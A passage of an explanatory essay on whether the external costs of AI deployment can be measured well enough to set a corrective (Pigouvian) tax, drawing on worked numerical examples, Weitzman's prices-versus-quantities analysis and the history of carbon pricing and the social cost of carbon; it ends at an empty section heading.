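# Can the harms of AI deployment be measured well enough to set a corrective tax?

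## What has to be known to set a corrective tax?

A corrective tax is a charge on an activity that harms outsiders, set so that whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1920. Governments have based taxes on petrol, alcohol, tobacco and carbon dioxide on this idea, some more closely than others. By 2026 legislators and researchers were discussing taxes on artificial intelligence (AI), partly on the same grounds. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists rising electricity bills, lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks among the harms that such taxes might address. Whether a tax could correct any of these depends on measurement. A government has to know how much damage one more unit of the activity does, find something countable to tax, and have grounds for charging one firm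 rather than another.

The damage that matters is external cost, or externality, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and are not paid for bearing it. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, described a person A who, while doing a paid service for B, also harms others who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which left townspeople with extra washing, cleaning and lamplight to pay for. Another was alcohol, because drinking made policemen and prisons necessary. A firm that counts only its private costs in such cases will produce too much.

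Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could strike a bargain, which would be an alternative to a tax. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the example of a landlord who pays a polluter to pollute less and recovers the money in higher rents. Such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiation costs and equally informed parties. Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, judge that most air and water pollution involves too many polluters and victims for bargaining to work, and AI harms that reach millions of strangers look no easier to settle this way.

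### Pigou's rule in numbers

In an invented example, several data centres in a town run on diesel generators and sell computing by the hour. An hour costs $40 to supply, and competition holds the price at $40. The first hour each day is worth $100 to its buyer, and each further hour is worth a dollar less than the one before. Buyers therefore take 60 hours a day, because the next hour would be worth no more than its price.

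If the smoke from each hour does $20 of damage to the neighbours, that $20 is the marginal external cost, which is the external cost of one more unit of the activity. Each hour then costs the town $60 in total, so the last 20 hours, which buyers value at between $40 and $60 each, cost more than they are worth. Pigou's rule is to set the tax per unit equal to the marginal external cost.

| | No tax | Tax of $20 an hour |
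|---|---|---|
| Private cost per hour | $40 | $40 |
| External cost per hour | $20 | $20 |
| Price to buyers | $40 | $60 |
| Hours sold per day | 60 | 40 |
| Damage to neighbours per day | $1,200 | $800 |
| Tax revenue per day | $0 | $800 |

The 20 hours that disappear were worth $50 on average and cost the town $60 each, so the town gains $200 a day. The other 40 hours, and their smoke, remain because they are worth more to their buyers than their full cost, including the damage.

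In that example every hour did equal damage, so the marginal figure was easy to find. Suppose instead that the first hour does almost no damage and each further hour does 50 cents more than the one before. An hour is worth keeping if its value covers the $40 of private cost plus its own damage. This holds up to 40 hours, where one more hour does $20 of damage, so the right tax is $20. At the current 60 hours, the neighbours lose about $900 a day. A regulator who knows only this total can divide it by 60 and set the tax at $15, the average damage per hour. A regulator who knows only the damage done by the sixtieth hour would set it at $30. The $15 tax would leave 45 hours and the $30 tax only 30, though either would be better than no tax in this example.

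According to Cropper and Oates, the proper tax equals marginal damage at the best attainable level of pollution, which may be far from today's level. To find that level, a regulator has to know how damage changes as the activity shrinks and what shrinking it would cost. A regulator could instead start from today's marginal damage and adjust the tax as pollution falls, but they warn that this may not lead to the right outcome. An estimate of what AI costs a country each year provides neither piece of information, so it can show that the problem is large but not what the tax rate should be.

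In *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024), the International Monetary Fund put the charge for data centres at $0.032 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, or $0.052 with the health effects of local air pollution included. The carbon part seems to be based on global climate goals rather than an estimate of damage, since the IMF describes its companion rate for cryptocurrency mining that way.

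A tax base, the quantity that a government taxes, can differ from the harm. The base of the IMF's charge is electricity, while the harm comes from emissions. Cropper and Oates hold that a corrective tax should fall on the harmful emission itself, not on a related input or output. In the earlier example of the town where each hour does $20 of damage, if a filter costing $5 an hour would halve the smoke, a tax on smoke would save an operator who fits it $10 an hour in tax. A tax on hours would give the operator no reason to fit the filter, because the tax would stay the same. Hours here are a proxy, a measurable quantity that a government taxes in place of a harm it cannot meter. A tax on electricity has the same weakness, because it does not fall when a data centre switches to cleaner power, so the IMF suggests pairing it with credits for contracts to buy zero-emission electricity.

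### Losses that a corrective tax should leave out

Critics of the AI industry often group quite different losses together. Solove (2026), in *AI's Tax on Society*, counts higher utility prices, scraped personal data, the lost livelihoods of replaced workers and chatbots that encourage self-harm among the costs that AI companies push onto everyone else. People do bear these losses, but not all of them are external costs in the sense that Pigou's rule requires.

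Some harms are pecuniary effects, meaning losses that reach people only through changed prices or wages and that someone else's gain matches. Some writers of Pigou's day wanted to hold a new process responsible for the value it destroyed in old machinery, which would have meant making railways compensate canals. Pigou called this a fallacy. He argued that if the old machines keep running at lower prices, their customers gain what their owners lose. If the new machines take over the work, they do so only because their total cost is below the running cost of the old ones, and the price falls by at least as much as the old owners would have earned. A tax therefore has nothing to correct. Jean-Jacques Laffont's definition in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, which the Cato Institute quotes, also excludes pecuniary effects by specifying that an external effect does "not work through the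 price system".

Excluding price effects is not always justified. Stiglitz and Greenwald, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, show that these effects cancel out only under demanding conditions. Where people cannot insure against every risk, or know less than they need to, there is almost always some tax that would help someone and hurt nobody. That tax can be hard to identify. Dávila and Korinek (2018), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, study economies where prices affect how much people can borrow. They find that some of the resulting distortions easily change sign, so a regulator could not assume in advance whether to tax or subsidise. Treating a price effect as a mere transfer can also overlook serious harm. *Pecuniary externalities* (2010), a post on the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*, imagines $500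 moving from a poor Haitian, who then dies, to a less poor Mexican, who buys a used motorbike.

For AI, the distinction matters most with jobs. Faivre and Cen say that replacing labour "is not itself an externality", and look for the external cost in its wider effects, such as the strain on public budgets. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) go further and argue that competitive automation can leave both workers and owners worse off, whereas a transfer would leave one side better off. Electricity bills can include both transfers and external costs. When demand from data centres drives up the market price of power, households lose what generators gain. When a utility builds lines for a data centre and spreads the expense over all its customers, households pay part of the cost of resources the data centre uses.

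Users can also harm themselves. A person who understands a risk and accepts it imposes no cost on anyone else, however bad the outcome. In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) point out that soda's damage to health is not the same as an external cost, because a drinker may reasonably think the pleasure is worth it. A tax can be justified by the harm that users overlook through ignorance or weak self-control, which economists call an internality. In their *Sin Taxes* (2023), the best tax, leaving aside differences between rich and poor, is the average marginal external cost plus the average marginal internality. The internality can be large. They estimate that American consumers overvalue sugary drinks by 0.8 to 1.1 cents an ounce, depending on income, and that the best tax is 1 to 2 cents an ounce. To estimate the internality, they had to measure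 people's nutrition knowledge and self-control. A tax on chatbots that feed their users' delusions would need comparable evidence about what users fail to foresee, which a count of the injured would not provide.

### From an activity to one firm's bill

To turn a harm into a charge on a particular company, a government has to work through a chain of five measurements:

1. the activity, such as kilowatt-hours drawn or tokens produced (tokens are the words and parts of words in which language models read and write);
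2. the physical or social effect of that activity, such as smoke inhaled or wages lost;
3. the money value of the effect;
4. the share of it due to AI and not to something else;
5. the share due to one firm.

The last two steps together make up attribution. The fifth step often involves a further choice between the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or workplace.

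A regulator can work along the chain from either end, and the two approaches give different kinds of answer. Starting from the activity, it estimates the damage done by one more unit and multiplies that by each firm's metered units. This estimate is already marginal, and finding each firm's share takes almost no extra work. Starting from a national total of harm, the regulator has to estimate AI's share of the total and then each company's share of AI's part. The result is an average, like the $15 in the town with rising damage.

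For the four harms, measurement starts at different points in the chain from activity to effect. For electricity it starts with the activity, because utilities already meter consumption, although Faivre and Cen note that AI's use is hard to separate from a data centre's other work. For job losses it starts with the effect, because labour statistics record who is out of work but not whether AI or ordinary productivity growth was the cause. For misinformation, a firm could measure the activity by counting the text its models produce, but nobody can readily trace a false belief or a bad decision back to particular outputs. For security risk, measurement has to start with a probability, because there is not yet any effect to observe.

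### Correcting, raising money and compensating

A tax can serve purposes other than correction, and each requires different facts. A treasury that wants revenue needs to know how large the base will be after taxpayers have adjusted to the tax. In the town of the example, an official who multiplied the original 60 hours by $20 would budget for $1,200 a day and collect $800. This overestimate grows as the tax discourages more of the harmful activity. If revenue is the only goal, nobody has to measure any damage, and a tax on profits will do.

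Compensation requires knowing who the victims are and how much each one lost. The tax alone is not enough to work out either. Where damage climbs with each hour, the $20 tax still collects $800 a day, but the neighbours' remaining losses come to only $400, because the earlier hours do less damage than the last. Cropper and Oates add that efficiency does not require compensation and that paying it can do harm. A neighbour who expects full payment for the smoke has no reason to shut the window or move.

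Legal liability can combine correction with compensation, and it requires different information from a tax. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, compares a tax with a rule that makes injurers pay for whatever harm occurs. To set the tax, the state has to estimate expected harm per unit in advance. To impose liability, it only has to measure harm that has already happened. If the tax cannot vary with how dangerous each firm is, the best available rate equals the average expected harm, which restrains careful firms too much and dangerous ones too little. A tax on activity alone also gives firms no reason to take precautions. Shavell's example is an oil tanker whose owner could train the crew better. Liability is imperfect too, because many victims never sue or cannot show who harmed them. Shavell concludes that courts should charge injurers for the full harm where they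 can, and that a tax should make up only for the suits nobody brings. He expects taxes to work better than liability for pollution of the air or large bodies of water, where a unit does about the same damage whoever releases it and suits are rare.

### Who ends up paying

The company that sends a tax to the treasury may not be the one that bears it. Economists use "incidence" to describe who bears a tax after prices and wages adjust. In the example, the data centres send the tax to the treasury, but because their costs per hour are flat, the price rises by the full $20 and their customers bear all of it.

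Passing the tax on to buyers is most of how a corrective tax works, though it may sound like a failure to make the polluter pay. At $60, buyers give up the 20 hours that were not worth their full cost. If the data centres had held the price at $40, buyers would have kept asking for 60 hours. Faivre and Cen describe three responses to a tax on the electricity that AI uses. A developer may use less, for instance by designing models that give shorter answers, may switch to more efficient methods, or may raise its prices, in which case customers cut back. All three can reduce the harm. Passing the tax on does not reduce the harm when customers cannot cut back, or when they move to an untaxed supplier that does as much damage.

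Whether a corrective tax is fair is a separate question. Allcott and colleagues report that American adults with household incomes below $25,000 consume about 200 calories a day from sugary drinks, compared with 117 for those above $75,000. A soda tax that shops pass on in full therefore takes more from the poor. A government can return the revenue to them and still discourage soda purchases, provided the refund does not depend on how much soda they buy.

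Market power is a further complication because a monopolist already sells less than would be best for society. A tax that reduces its sales further can in principle do more harm than the pollution it prevents. Cropper and Oates cite estimates by Oates and Diana Strassmann that this loss is typically well below the gain from cleaner air. A regulator would have to redo those estimates for AI, where a few companies build the leading models.

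## How wrong can the rate be before the tax does harm?

No government is likely to know the exact marginal external cost of an AI service. Faivre and Cen repeat a warning from the economics literature that corrective taxes are ineffective when social costs are hard to estimate. Whether that is right depends on how much is lost when the rate is wrong, which is easy to work out in simple cases. Setting the rate somewhat too low loses surprisingly little of the tax's benefit, but setting it far too high can be worse than having no tax.

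### The cost of a wrong rate

In the simplest version of the town example, computing costs $40 an hour and each dollar of tax reduces use by one hour a day. Each hour cut spares the neighbours $20 of damage, but a buyer loses whatever that hour was worth to them above $40. This loss is almost nothing for the first hour cut and equals the tax for the last, so it averages half the tax. The tax payments themselves are not a loss to the town, because the treasury receives them.

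| Tax per hour | Hours sold per day | Damage avoided | Value buyers lose | Net gain per day | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 | $200 | $50 | $150 | 75% |
| $20 | 40 | $400 | $200 | $200 | 100% |
| $30 | 30 | $600 | $450 | $150 | 75% |
| $40 | 20 | $800 | $800 | $0 | 0% |
| $60 | 0 | $1,200 | $1,800 | −$600 | −300% |

The same steps give a general formula. Let d be the damage per unit and t the tax, and suppose each dollar of tax removes b units. The tax then removes bt units, which spares outsiders btd and costs buyers bt × t/2. The gain is b(td − t²/2), and it is largest when t equals d, where it comes to bd²/2. Dividing the first gain by the second gives the share of the possible gain that the tax captures:

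share = 1 − (1 − t/d)²

The linear model in Kotchen's *Taxing Externalities* (2022) gives the same result when the product isn't already taxed. The strength of buyers' response, b, cancels out, so a regulator can work out what share of the possible gain a tax captures without knowing it. Half the right rate captures 75% of the gain, and twice the right rate captures none. Three times the right rate causes a net loss three times as large as the gain from the right rate.

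The formula also holds where damage rises steadily with activity, as long as d is the right rate and not today's damage. In the version of the town with rising damage, where the right rate was also $20, the mistaken $15 tax achieves 94% of the possible gain and the mistaken $30 tax achieves 75%.

A low estimate is therefore safer. Any tax between zero and the right rate improves on no tax, while anything above twice the right rate does harm. A regulator who knows only that the damage is between $10 and $40 can charge $10 and be sure of some gain. If the damage is actually $40, the $10 tax still achieves 44% of the gain from the right tax. But if the damage is $10, a $40 tax causes a net loss eight times as large as the gain from the right tax.

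But the safest rate does not give the best average result. Suppose damage is equally likely to be $10 or $30 an hour. A $10 tax gains the town $50 a day in the first case and $250 in the second, an average of $150. A $20 tax gains nothing in the first case and $400 in the second, an average of $200. The lower tax guards against doing harm, but here it reduces the average gain by $50 a day. *(Private)-Retroactive Carbon Pricing [(P)ReCaP]* (2022) cites a 2012 argument by Weisbach that governments should charge the expected harm and revise the charge as they learn more. It also cites writers who would add a premium to the carbon price, because each tonne avoided also makes a catastrophe a little less likely.

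### When a low rate is not the safe choice

The formula assumes that people's responses to the tax are linear. *Near term carbon tax policy in the US Economy* (Roth, Adams and colleagues, 2020) tested wrong rates in a detailed model of the American energy system up to 2030, in which responses are not linear. Charging about $35 a tonne when the true damage is about $100 forgoes $353 billion of net benefit, while charging $100 when the damage is $35 forgoes $94 billion. If responses were linear, the two losses would be equal, because both rates are wrong by $65.

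The difference comes from how quickly cheap ways of cutting emissions run out. Power companies in the model can switch from coal to gas, wind or solar at moderate cost, but heavy lorries have almost no affordable alternative before 2030. Past a certain point, a higher tax raises more revenue but barely changes anything else. When true damage was $35, the $100 tax still produced a net gain of $15 billion, although the formula would predict a loss from a tax nearly three times the right rate. Roth and colleagues conclude that for carbon it is better to err on the high side, though a low rate still beats no tax in their model. For AI, the answer would depend on how soon developers and data centres run out of cheap ways to reduce the harm.

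The formula also assumes that nothing else distorts the price. If the product is already taxed, adding a new tax at the right rate can push the total too high. Kotchen estimates the effect of a carbon tax of $50 a tonne, assuming that each tonne does $50 of damage. The tax yields about $12 of net benefit for each dollar of revenue on coal, but a small net loss on petrol, because American fuel taxes already charge drivers for much of the harm.

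Market power can make even a low rate harmful. Suppose one company owned all the data centres in the town. It would earn the most by selling 30 hours a day at $70 each, which is 10 fewer than is best for the town. A tax of $20 an hour, equal to the damage, would cut sales to 20 hours and leave the town $150 a day worse off. Any smaller tax would do some harm too. Menzilcioglu (2025) notes that the best policy in such an industry needs a subsidy on output as well as a charge for pollution.

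Finally, running the tax costs money. A $2 tax in the competitive version of the town would gain $38 a day, and meters and inspectors could easily cost more than that. Kotchen gives the example of a real proposal, a tax on aircraft noise that a team of economists recommended in 1999. From their figures he calculates a net gain of $184 million on revenue of about $12 billion, so administrative costs of just over 1.5% of revenue would have wiped out the benefit.

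### Harms that differ from unit to unit

So far we have assumed that every unit does the same damage, or damage that depends only on the total. Many harms vary much more from unit to unit. The same amount of computing may run on wind power or on diesel, and a chatbot may write a recipe or a fraudulent email. *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, a law review article, argues that a uniform tax is easy to design only if everyone's additional activity does the same harm, and that economists should be less enthusiastic about such taxes where the harm varies.

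How much a uniform rate loses depends on how widely the harms are spread. If buyers of every unit respond equally to a tax, the best single rate is the average harm. By the reasoning above, it produces a gain proportional to the square of that average. Separate rates for each unit would produce a gain proportional to the average of the squared harms. The uniform rate therefore captures this share:

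share = (mean harm)² ÷ mean of squared harm

If half the units do $40 of harm and half do $60, the mean is $50. A flat $50 tax then captures 96% of the gain, which is the square of the mean (2,500) divided by the mean of the squares (2,600). If the harms are $10 and $90, the mean is still $50, but the share falls to 61%. If one unit in a hundred does all the harm, the share is 1%. In that last case the tax falls almost entirely on harmless activity and is too low to discourage the harmful unit, which is the difficulty with a flat tax on tokens.

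Buyers may also respond differently to the tax. If buyers of the units that do $40 of harm cut back three times as readily as buyers of the units that do $60, the best single rate is $45, because the tax mostly reduces purchases of the less harmful units.

A government can often do better than a flat rate by varying the tax with something it can measure, even if that quantity is only loosely related to the harm. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple way to calculate how much better. Suppose an analyst plots each product's true harm against the measured quantity and draws the best-fitting straight line. R² is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the possible gain over a flat rate that a tax following the line would achieve.

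The loss from a wrong tax rate grows with the square of the error. An ordinary regression line minimizes the sum of squared errors, so it is also the best tax schedule the government can base on that measurement.

The "remaining gain" is what perfect rates would add to a flat tax at the average harm. How much a low R² matters therefore depends on what share of the total possible gain the flat tax already captures. With harms of $40 and $60, a measurement with an R² of 0.25 raises that share only from 96% to 97%. If one unit in a hundred does all the harm, the same R² raises it from 1% to about 26%.

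The result holds only if each product's damage per unit stays fixed, responses are close to linear, and close substitutes do not tend to have similar errors in their tax rates. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the last condition with simulated car sales. Their central estimate of the captured share was 24%, and it varied only between 19% and 27% under different patterns of substitution.

One of the four cases the method was applied to was American fuel-economy standards, which still relied on laboratory tests from 1978, although regulators had introduced more realistic tests in 2008. The old ratings were too generous on average, and more so for some models than for others. Even so, the R² between the two sets of ratings was above 0.97, so random errors in individual models' ratings did little damage. A policy based on the old tests keeps more than 95% of the gain, but only if the regulator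 corrects for the average overstatement. Without that correction, the whole policy would have been too lenient.

Leaving out a major cause of the harm was much more expensive. A car's lifetime emissions depend on both its fuel economy and how far people drive it before scrapping it, but the standards ignore distance. Using odometer readings from Californian emissions inspections, Jacobsen and colleagues found that a policy based on fuel economy alone achieves about a quarter to a third of the gain from one that also counts lifetime mileage. For 1990 model-year cars, perfect rates would have been worth about $3.5 billion more than a flat tax, and rates based on fuel economy would have secured $0.8 billion of that.

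The third case was electricity pricing, where the error is a gap between price and production cost rather than an external cost. Households usually pay the same price at all hours, though the cost of generating power changes constantly. In 2012 data from a large wholesale market in the eastern United States, separate peak and off-peak prices captured 4% of the gain from hourly pricing. Setting a different price for every combination of hour, weekday and month captured 43%.

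In the last case, a national tax on refrigerators based on their electricity use would ignore location, although a refrigerator causes more carbon emissions where the local grid burns more coal. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the tax would still keep 90% to 96% of the gain, depending on how finely they divided the country. Nearly every American household has one refrigerator and buys it locally. If the tax is too low in a region with a dirty grid, it is too low for every model there, so it hardly distorts the choice between models. A company deciding where to build a data centre is choosing between regions, so the same error could matter much more.

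### Choosing a target instead of a damage figure

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, doubted that governments could usually find the right rate. Too many activities harm too many people, and some of the most important effects, such as illness or an ugly landscape, are hard to express in money. Even a perfect measurement of present damage would not be enough. They imagine a factory where each additional unit of output now does 50 cents of damage. After the factory fitted smoke controls and made its other worthwhile adjustments, another unit would do only 20 cents of damage. The right tax is 20 cents, but nobody has yet observed the damage under those conditions. If responses are linear, a 50-cent tax would be worse than no tax, since it is two and a half times the right rate.

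Their substitute starts from a target, such as how much sulphur dioxide a public authority will accept in a city's air. The authority taxes every source at the same rate per unit of emissions and raises the rate until the air meets the target. It never has to put a price on the damage, but it does need to measure the air reliably to know when to stop raising the tax.

A tax that reaches the target in this way does so at the lowest possible cost. Suppose the city wants to halve its emissions and factory A can cut a tonne for a tenth of what it costs factory B. Ordering both to cut by half would waste money. Under a tax, each factory cuts until the next tonne would cost more than the tax, so A makes most of the cuts, and the authority doesn't need to know either factory's costs. Baumol and Oates cite a study of water quality in which uniform charges would have cost about half as much as direct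 controls. A tax minimises the cost even if firms don't maximise profit, provided that they produce their chosen output as cheaply as they can.

The target can still be wrong. If a town council chose a target of 30 hours of computing a day, it would end up with a $30 tax and 75% of the possible gain, just as if it had overestimated the damage at $30. If it chose 10 hours, the town would be worse off than with no policy. Baumol and Oates suggest tightening a standard that proves unexpectedly cheap to meet, but they acknowledge that repeated changes are costly for firms that have already built their plants.

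For this reason they would use the method only sparingly. Regulators set a standard because they don't know enough to do better, and the same ignorance means that "we can hardly be sure of their consequences", as they write of such standards. They consider the method justified where the present situation clearly imposes high costs on society and firms can reduce the activity substantially without great expense. If the benefit of a reduction is small or doubtful, it may not cover the cost of administration. They think that air and water pollution meet both conditions, and that rejecting a rough standard in such cases would be "a kind of perverse perfectionism". Governments later took a similar approach to setting climate targets.

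### A tax or a limit on quantity

An authority with a target could also impose it as a limit. If the authority knows everything, a tax and a limit give the same result. In the town, a $20 tax leads to 40 hours a day, and a limit of 40 hours, with permits that the data centres can trade, leads to a permit price of $20. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), showed that the results differ when the authority is unsure what it will cost to cut back. A tax fixes what firms pay for the last unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a limit does the reverse.

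Suppose computing proves more useful than the council expected, and every hour is worth $20 more to its buyer. With a $20 tax, sales rise from 40 hours to 60. That is the right outcome if each hour still does $20 of damage, because the extra hours are worth more than their full cost. A 40-hour limit would block them and cost the town $200 a day. But suppose 40 hours of smoke is harmless and anything beyond it makes the town's air dangerous. The limit would then protect people better than the tax, because sales would still rise to 60 hours under the tax.

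Weitzman's formula covers the cases between these extremes. Let c be how steeply the cost of cutting one more unit rises, b how steeply the damage from one more unit rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of cutting. The expected advantage of the tax over the limit is:

advantage = σ²(c − b) ÷ 2c²

In the town c is 1, and with constant damage b is 0. If the value of an hour is equally likely to be $20 above or below the council's estimate, σ² is 400 and the tax is better than the limit by $200 a day. If damage instead rose by $2 with each additional hour, the limit would be better by the same amount. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) restates the rule that a tax is preferable when the marginal benefit of cutting pollution is flatter than the marginal cost, and a limit when it is steeper.

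Uncertainty about the size of the damage does not appear in the formula, because it makes a tax and a limit equally likely to miss. A government therefore has no reason to prefer a limit just because it does not know how much an AI service harms people. The exception is when damage tends to be high at the same times as the cost of cutting back. This favours a limit, because a tax would lead firms to cut back least when it matters most.

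Whether the harm has a threshold matters more. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster, or far too many. Carbon dioxide is close to the opposite case, because the damage comes from the stock built up in the atmosphere, and emissions over five or ten years add only a small fraction to it. Each further tonne in that period does about the same harm, which strongly favours a tax.

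Kaplow and Shavell (2002) object that the case for limits depends on an artificial restriction, because Weitzman compares a limit with a single fixed tax rate even where harm rises with quantity. They argue that a tax is superior if the state can charge a rate that rises with the harm, or correct the rate when it proves wrong. Weitzman had accepted in 1974 that his comparison would not matter if regulators could adjust continually and firms could respond at once. He thought this unrealistic, because elaborate schedules are costly to draw up and hard to understand, and firms have to live with each decision until the next revision. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly a government can change a tax. A rate that a legislature writes into law and revisits every few years is close to the fixed rate in Weitzman's model.

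## How did carbon pricing proceed without an agreed damage figure?

Finland began taxing carbon dioxide in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, at about the time the first academic estimates of its damage appeared. Governments still disagree about how much damage a tonne does, and official American estimates alone have ranged from $1 to $380. Carbon pricing spread anyway because a government can count the tonnes emitted and choose a price without agreeing on a damage figure.

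### Computing the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of all future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, which makes it the marginal external cost that Pigou's rule calls for. To compute it, a modeller simulates the world's future twice, adding a small pulse of emissions to the second run, and compares the two. The work has four steps:

1. **Emissions.** The modeller projects population, income and emissions over a century or more, then adds the pulse.
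2. **Warming.** A climate model turns the pulse into extra warming in each later year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, estimated in 2021 that a thousand billion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so a billion tonnes add less than a two-thousandth of a degree.
3. **Damage.** Equations called damage functions convert the warming into lost harvests, deaths, cooling bills and flooded property, each with a money value.
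4. **Discounting.** The modeller shrinks each future loss to its value today and adds up the results.

If ΔDₜ is the extra damage in year t for each extra tonne and r is the yearly discount rate, then:

social cost of carbon = sum over all years of ΔDₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

The choice of discount rate, r, has a large effect because much of the damage lies decades ahead. Viaene, in *Climate Economics with Arvid Viaene*, gives the example of $1,000 of damage in 100 years, which is worth $52 today at a rate of 3%. At 7% the same damage is worth about $1, and at 1.5% it is worth $226. Better climate data would not settle the choice, because some economists infer the rate from financial markets and others treat it as an ethical judgement about people not yet born.

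Damage functions are the other large source of disagreement. *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) estimated $185 a tonne, when the federal figure was $51. Deaths from heat and losses in farming made up about $174 of the $185, so the total depended heavily on two bodies of research. The research on farming has already shifted. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a 2026 study in which Frances Moore and colleagues cut farm damage from $95 a tonne to $29 and added $41 for work lost to heat. Their total fell only from $204 to $179 because the addition partly offset the cut.

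A different statistical method gives a far higher estimate. Earlier studies mostly compared a country's output in its own warm and cool years. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) uses natural swings in global temperature, which track extreme weather more closely than local temperatures do, and finds that 1°C of warming cuts world output by over 20% in the long run. But there is only one global average temperature each year, so the method has few observations for separating the effect of warming from everything else that affected the world economy.

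| Study | Dollars per tonne | Spread, or what drives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rennert and colleagues | $185 | 90% of model runs between $44 and $413 |
| Moore and colleagues, as Nordqvist reports | $179 | Heat-related work losses alone between $1 and $108 |
| *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* | $283 | 1,823 published estimates, reweighted for what experts think they omit |
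| Bilal and Känzig | Over $1,200 | Damage estimated from global, not local, temperature |

### Official values in the United States

American agencies needed a figure because they have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and in 2007 a federal court rejected counting carbon damage as zero. The values below, except those in the last row, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

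| Administration | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $50 for emissions in 2030 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| Trump, 2019 | $1 to $8 (2016 dollars) | 7% to 3% | United States only |
| Biden, 2021 | $89 for emissions in 2030 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| Biden, 2023 | $140 to $380 for emissions in 2030 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |
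| Trump, since May 2025 | No official value | None | Agencies told not to put a money value on it |

Press reports more often quote the 2021 estimate of $51 and the 2023 estimate of $190, which are the central values for emissions in 2020. The table shows two separate causes of the increase under Biden. With the discount rate held at 2.5%, newer models raised the figure for 2030 from $89 to $140. Lowering the rate to 1.5% then raised it to $380. The fall under Trump came from a high discount rate and from leaving out harm to foreigners. Leaving out that harm is hard to defend in a corrective tax, since most of the people harmed by a tonne of emissions live outside the country that emitted it.

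The second Trump administration abandoned the social cost of carbon calculation. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies that the uncertainties were "too great", from whether emissions change the climate to which discount rate to use. Researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already varied the assumptions in one of the main models and judged that model not ready for use in policy (Frei, Dayaratna and Gae, 2025, *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model*).

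The estimates vary so widely that, as the critics say, no single figure deserves much confidence. But an agency that leaves the damage out of its analysis treats it as zero, which is outside the range of every estimate in the tables above. The omission can decide whether a rule appears worthwhile. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and its analysis of the repeal put no price on climate damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the EPA expected 8.3 billion extra tonnes of emissions by 2055 and estimated the repeal's value at between a net cost of $180 billion and a net benefit of $920 billion. At $190 a tonne, those emissions would do roughly $1.6 trillion of damage, enough to turn even the best case into a net cost. At $8 a tonne, they would do $66 billion of damage, which would hardly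 change the best case.

All of this concerned regulation, because the United States has no federal carbon tax. Some states still use the social cost of carbon. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to it.

### The prices that governments charge

Governments price carbon through either a tax or an emissions trading system (ETS), in which firms trade permits under a limit on total emissions or on emissions per unit of output. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 such policies. Together they cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and they raised $107 billion in 2025. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, about twice what it was ten years ago.

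The formula for a wrong rate gives a rough estimate of how far short these prices fall. The table uses 2026 prices from the World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* and an assumed $190 of damage per tonne.

| Scheme | Price per tonne | What sets the price | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, tax | $170 | Parliament, every year | 99% |
| Sweden, tax | $155 | Government | 97% |
| European Union, ETS | $85 | Trading under a cap | 69% |
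| United Kingdom, ETS | $55 | Trading under a cap, with a minimum auction price | 50% |
| World average | $21 | | 21% |
| China, national ETS | $12 | Trading, with free permits tied to output | 12% |

These shares apply only to the emissions each scheme covers, and they are probably a little high because the $190 damage figure is in 2020 dollars. They also assume that responses are linear, but Roth and colleagues found that they were not for American energy. If the damage is really $1,200 a tonne, the European price achieves 14% of the possible gain. Every price in the table is below both damage figures, which is the safer direction for an error.

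The World Bank also warns that these prices are not directly comparable, because schemes compensate firms differently. Many give out free permits in proportion to output. Suppose a steelworks emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and receives free permits for 1.8. At the Canadian industrial price of C$95, it pays C$19 per tonne of steel, instead of the C$190 it would pay under a full charge. It still saves C$95 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids by running more cleanly. But the scheme gives the steelworks little reason to make less steel and its customers little reason to buy less, which a corrective tax is also meant to do.

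Changes in permit prices are further evidence that the prices do not follow damage. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that over the past year the price rose 64% in South Korea and fell 26% in New Zealand. These changes came from how many permits firms wanted and how many they could get, since the climate harm from a tonne of South Korean emissions did not rise 64% in a year.

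### Replacing the damage figure with a target

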